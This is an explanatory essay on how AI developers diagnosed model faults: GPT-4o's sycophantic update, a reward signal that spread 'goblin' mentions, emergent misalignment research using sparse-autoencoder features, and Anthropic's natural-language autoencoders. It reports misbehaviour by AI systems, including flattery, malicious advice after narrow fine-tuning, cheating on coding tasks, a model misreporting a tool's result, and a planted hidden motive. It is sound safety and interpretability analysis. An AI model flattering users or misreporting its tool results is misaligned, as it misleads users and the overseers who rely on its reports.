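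OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none required for release measured sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting it because the measures OpenAI uses in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, it raises the model's score both in training and in the test. A larger A/B test would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

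According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal review. In either case, managers relied on favourable user data despite the testers' warning.

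#### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided the update was a failure. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday 28 April it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

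OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known as GG. Chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company's leaders had also begun to receive strange emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The rollback therefore removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI released a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August.

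#### How well OpenAI established the cause

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison had called this "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer account of 2 May. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post named after that account, Willison (2025) compared the account to a good post-mortem for a service outage.

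In its longer account, OpenAI was open about the tests and the decision to release, but cautious about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to the kinds of exchanges users liked.

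To settle the question, OpenAI could have trained the model again without the new signal and measured the flattery, but neither account includes this experiment. Testing the feedback, memory and data changes in every combination would take eight training runs, which would be expensive but would show whether one change was enough by itself. The new signal can't explain why the March version, GG, was already too flattering, because OpenAI didn't introduce the signal until April. User feedback probably made an existing fault worse.

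OpenAI changed its release rules as well as the model. Its safety tests could already stop a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company now promised to treat personality, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned a sycophancy test, an optional trial phase for interested users, and announcements of small updates as well as large ones. A sycophancy test can detect this fault if it returns. The rule about testers' judgement may be more valuable because it could stop a fault that no test covers yet, but it works only if managers will delay a popular product because testers feel something is wrong.

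### The goblins

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Nobody was especially alarmed, because a single "goblin" in an answer is harmless.

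Mentions of goblins increased more with GPT-5.4. The company found a pattern by slicing, the method used to find the kettle shop's trouble with "thanks". ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins.

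To see how strong this clue was, suppose that 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions. The Nerdy personality would have written 2,500 of the responses and 200 of the mentions, which is 8 mentions per 100 responses. The other 97,500 responses would have contained 100 mentions, or about 0.1 per 100. The totals are invented, but the ratio depends only on OpenAI's percentages:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

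Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in all the others. As OpenAI points out, a general fashion for goblins on the internet would have spread them more evenly. But we can't tell from this figure alone how much of the difference came from the prompt, the training or the users. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may, for example, ask more questions about fantasy games.

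The change over time suggests that training played a part. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, citing OpenAI's chart, reports that mentions under the "Nerdy" personality rose by 3,881 per cent between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They rose by 737 per cent under "Quirky" and 265 per cent under "Friendly", and fell under "Efficient" and "Professional". Unless the prompt or its users changed a great deal, something about the new model must explain most of the rise.

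#### Comparing the rewards

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that the company examined.

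If mentioning creatures had no effect on this signal, it would have been higher for outputs with creatures in about half of the datasets and lower in the rest. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that can give 76.2 per cent is 21, with the signal higher in 16 of them. A fair coin tossed 21 times gives 16 or more heads only about 1.3 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, provided the datasets were reasonably independent.

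Comparing answers to the same task also rules out the possibility that some tasks both invite goblins and get higher scores, but the answers may still differ in style. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could take 1,000 answers that mention goblins, replace each creature with a plain word such as "bug", and score them again. If the scores fell, the signal rewarded the creatures themselves; if they stayed the same, the goblins were a by-product of a style that the company wanted.

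OpenAI also doesn't explain why the reward favoured such words. A scorer might treat any whimsical image as a sign of playfulness, but then it is unclear why the reward favoured goblins so much more than, say, wizards. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already writes occasionally, so chance early in training may have determined which creatures it reinforced. Removing a signal that rewards goblins stops the goblins, but if the signal rewards any superficial mark of whimsy, a replacement built the same way may encourage a different verbal habit.

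#### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from responses without it. The company therefore tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions went from 4 to 8 per 100 answers with the prompt, they might go from 1 to 2 per 1,000 without it. This is plausible because the same weights produce both kinds of answer, and reinforcement learning does not confine a change to the prompts where the reward applied.

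According to PC Gamer's reading of the chart, however, mentions grew about 40-fold under Nerdy but less than fourfold under Friendly. One set of figures comes from samples during training and the other compares two released models, so they don't directly contradict each other, but OpenAI does not reconcile them.

The company also describes a feedback loop. Some of the playful answers that earn a high reward mention goblins, so the model learns to mention them more often. Developers then use some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. If each generation doubled the rate and passed it on, 1 mention per 1,000 answers would become 32 per 1,000 after five generations. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also led to the discovery that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused, while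 most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins dropped. It also removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. PC Gamer called this a band-aid, which is fair for GPT-5.5, but the changes to rewards and data were meant for models OpenAI had yet to train.

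#### Was the reward the cause?

The goblins returned in GPT-5.5, which is good evidence that the habit did not depend on the Nerdy prompt. Their return doesn't show how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from reused answers. The drop in March is even weaker evidence about the reward, because OpenAI had removed a prompt from the product without changing GPT-5.4's weights. The best test would be to train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the suspect reward and one without, and compare how often they mention goblins. OpenAI's account doesn't include this comparison or results from any model trained after the repairs.

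*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what a test of this kind looks like. In its experiments, one model acts as a judge and scores another model's answers, and a trait of the judge can pass to the model in training through the scores alone. To find out which part of the reward carried the trait, the researchers had a second judge score every answer too. They called the average of the two scores c and half the difference s, and trained the model on:

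reward = c + αs

When α is 1, the reward is the original judge's score. If that judge gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.7, then c is 0.8, s is 0.1 and the reward is 0.9. When α is 0, the reward is 0.8, which reflects only what the judges have in common. In both settings the researchers tested this way, the model no longer picked up the trait when α was 0, but it still learned the format of the task. The part they removed accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in the reward. A slight preference for goblins could therefore have had a large effect, and OpenAI could have tested this by removing that preference from the Nerdy reward and keeping the rest.

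### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can easily count how often a chatbot mentions goblins, but no single word marks a general readiness to give harmful advice, and its connection with the training data may be far from obvious. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where narrow training on bad examples causes misbehaviour across many subjects.

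Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, among other things, when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not cause misalignment.

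Misalignment also spread when the researchers trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, with a scorer that gave higher rewards to inaccurate answers. The model received only a score for each answer, never a bad answer to copy. The written reasoning of some models trained this way mentioned taking on a character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

#### Finding features inside the model

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues looked at GPT-4o's activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each list into a few patterns from a large catalogue. Each pattern, or feature, is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

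This catalogue had 2.1 million features. The researchers ran the model on 44 revealing questions before and after the bad training, and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen the most. A rise is only a correlation, so they then changed the features directly, a technique called steering. Steering adds a multiple, α, of the feature's direction, d, to the activations, h:

new h = h + αd

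Suppose h and d each have only two numbers, with h = (2, 1), d = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5. Adding αd to h gives new activations of (5, 5). The feature's strength is the sum of each activation times the matching number in d, so it rises from 2 to 7. A negative α would weaken the feature.

Ten features had the strongest effects. The most powerful was active mainly on the speech of morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the badly trained models made such answers less frequent. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

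Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character in pre-training. In their view, strengthening a villainous one is an easy way to make bad car advice more likely, but it also makes the villain's other behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features connected with a helpful assistant contributed to good behaviour and became weaker after the bad training.

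#### An early warning and a quick repair

The toxic-persona feature might warn developers of misalignment before their ordinary tests do. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, or 75 per cent of the code was insecure. The feature was noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Its activity also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but passed the same misalignment test.

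Correcting the model took little training. The researchers trained the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code for 35 more steps on secure code, using four examples per step, or 140 in all. Misaligned answers almost disappeared, with one ambiguous case left. Training on the same amount of good health advice, which had nothing to do with code, reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.5 per cent. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had mainly suppressed the spread of the misbehaviour and left more of the original fault in place.

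*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that such quick repairs can result largely from differences in answer length. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but the answers in the good and bad training examples differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the quick repair disappeared, and they could make a model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. A developer who repairs a model with new examples therefore needs to match them to the old ones in length and format, or the test may measure the effect of those differences instead.

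Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could provoke it reliably, and had copies of the model from just before and after a short period of training. OpenAI's engineers had none of these advantages with GPT-4o's flattery, which appeared when they made several changes at once.

#### A feature shared by flattery and malice

The features that change most during training may not be the ones that cause the misbehaviour, especially after broad training that changes many things. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) address this problem in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, using a method that needs only the faulty model. They give it one prompt repeatedly, collect a good answer and a bad one, and estimate how much each feature contributed to the difference.

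The researchers could measure a feature's effect exactly by resetting it to its average level and seeing how much less likely the bad answer became, but doing this for about two million features would take too long. Instead, they estimate the effect by multiplying how quickly the loss on the answer falls as the feature gets stronger by how far the feature is above its average. They can calculate both quantities for all the features at once. If the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit and the feature is 3 units above average, resetting it should raise the loss by about 0.9. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, the bad answer would become about 41 per cent as likely as before. The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a steady rate, so the researchers checked the leading features by steering.

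They applied the method to a model that had learned bad health advice, using 35 pairs of answers, and to one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, using 148 pairs. The same feature, which they called "provocative", ranked highest in both cases. It was most active on angry political writing. Strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsement by 40 per cent, more than any other feature they tested.

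This is surprising because flattery and malice look like opposite faults, but a tendency toward exaggerated language might encourage both. The result does not explain the April 2025 update, since Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't say that their second model is that version of GPT-4o. However, it suggests that a company investigating one fault should check whether the same feature causes others.

### Disagreement over personas

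*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar features in four open models. Models trained on subtly harmful advice gave misaligned answers to 17 to 35 per cent of the test questions, while models trained on good advice gave almost none. One feature was active on attempts to turn a chatbot into an "evil" version of itself, and steering that feature alone raised the rate of misaligned answers in one well-behaved model to 62 per cent.

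Any strong interference with a model might make it misbehave, so the researchers also steered 50 randomly chosen features in each of three models. The highest misalignment rates averaged between 0.06 and 0.20 per cent for random features, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for features chosen for their meaning. Only about a fifth of the features chosen for their meaning caused any misalignment. How much a feature had changed during training did not predict how much misalignment it caused, which supports Dupre la Tour and Mossing's criticism of the older method.

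Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Training the models on these pages did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Finding text that activates a harmful feature is therefore not enough to show that the text caused the harm.

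Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, that the misbehaviour spreads predictably to questions that resemble the training data. For each of 822 questions, they measured how far the original model's activations were from the average for the training examples. Closer questions tended to get worse answers after training. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that distance perfectly predicted how the answers ranked. By contrast, models told to play an evil character misbehaved regardless of distance. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is not a wholesale switch to an evil persona.

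They also found that presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced the misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. Training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice changed models in similar internal directions, but the direction for insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse.

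These results are evidence against the idea that there is a single misalignment direction that developers could remove from any model. They are weaker evidence against the claim that training strengthens certain features and that those features affect behaviour. Wang and colleagues had already found that insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern of features and misbehaviour. Steering a feature can change a model's behaviour even if the feature does not explain which questions will bring out the fault. Distance from the training data may be the better guide for developers choosing which questions to test, and they can use steering to check a suspected mechanism.

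### What the methods have found in Claude

In most of these experiments, the researchers created the fault themselves. Anthropic has also used related methods on Claude models before release, when nobody had planted a fault. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model describes the activations, and a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

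An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the Russian case, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The user had mentioned vodka, which could have prompted the Russian, but references to Russian appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples in the data. The diagnosis is convincing because they predicted a specific fault before anyone had seen it, though they don't report retraining the model without those examples.

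The researchers also investigated why Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported tool results. In one test, they rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of the correct 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own figure. A separate method that traces how features influence an answer supported this. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only as the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. An engineer who saw only the output could easily have assumed that the model had misread the tool's result.

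The tool also produces false details. It has described a text as containing phrases that were not there. The researchers can catch such errors by reading the text, but they have no similar way to check statements about the model's reasoning. They trust general themes more than specifics, and they give more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens. They also look for confirmation by other methods. The tool needs a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of tokens about each set of activations, so Anthropic can't run it on everything a model does.

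Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which researchers already knew the cause of a model's odd habits. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that caused dozens of them, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated investigator without access to the training data identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the paper's new tool, and in less than 3 per cent with other tools. At 15 per cent, five independent attempts would have about a 56 per cent chance of including the right answer, but they would also produce several wrong ones, and someone would still have to work out which to believe.
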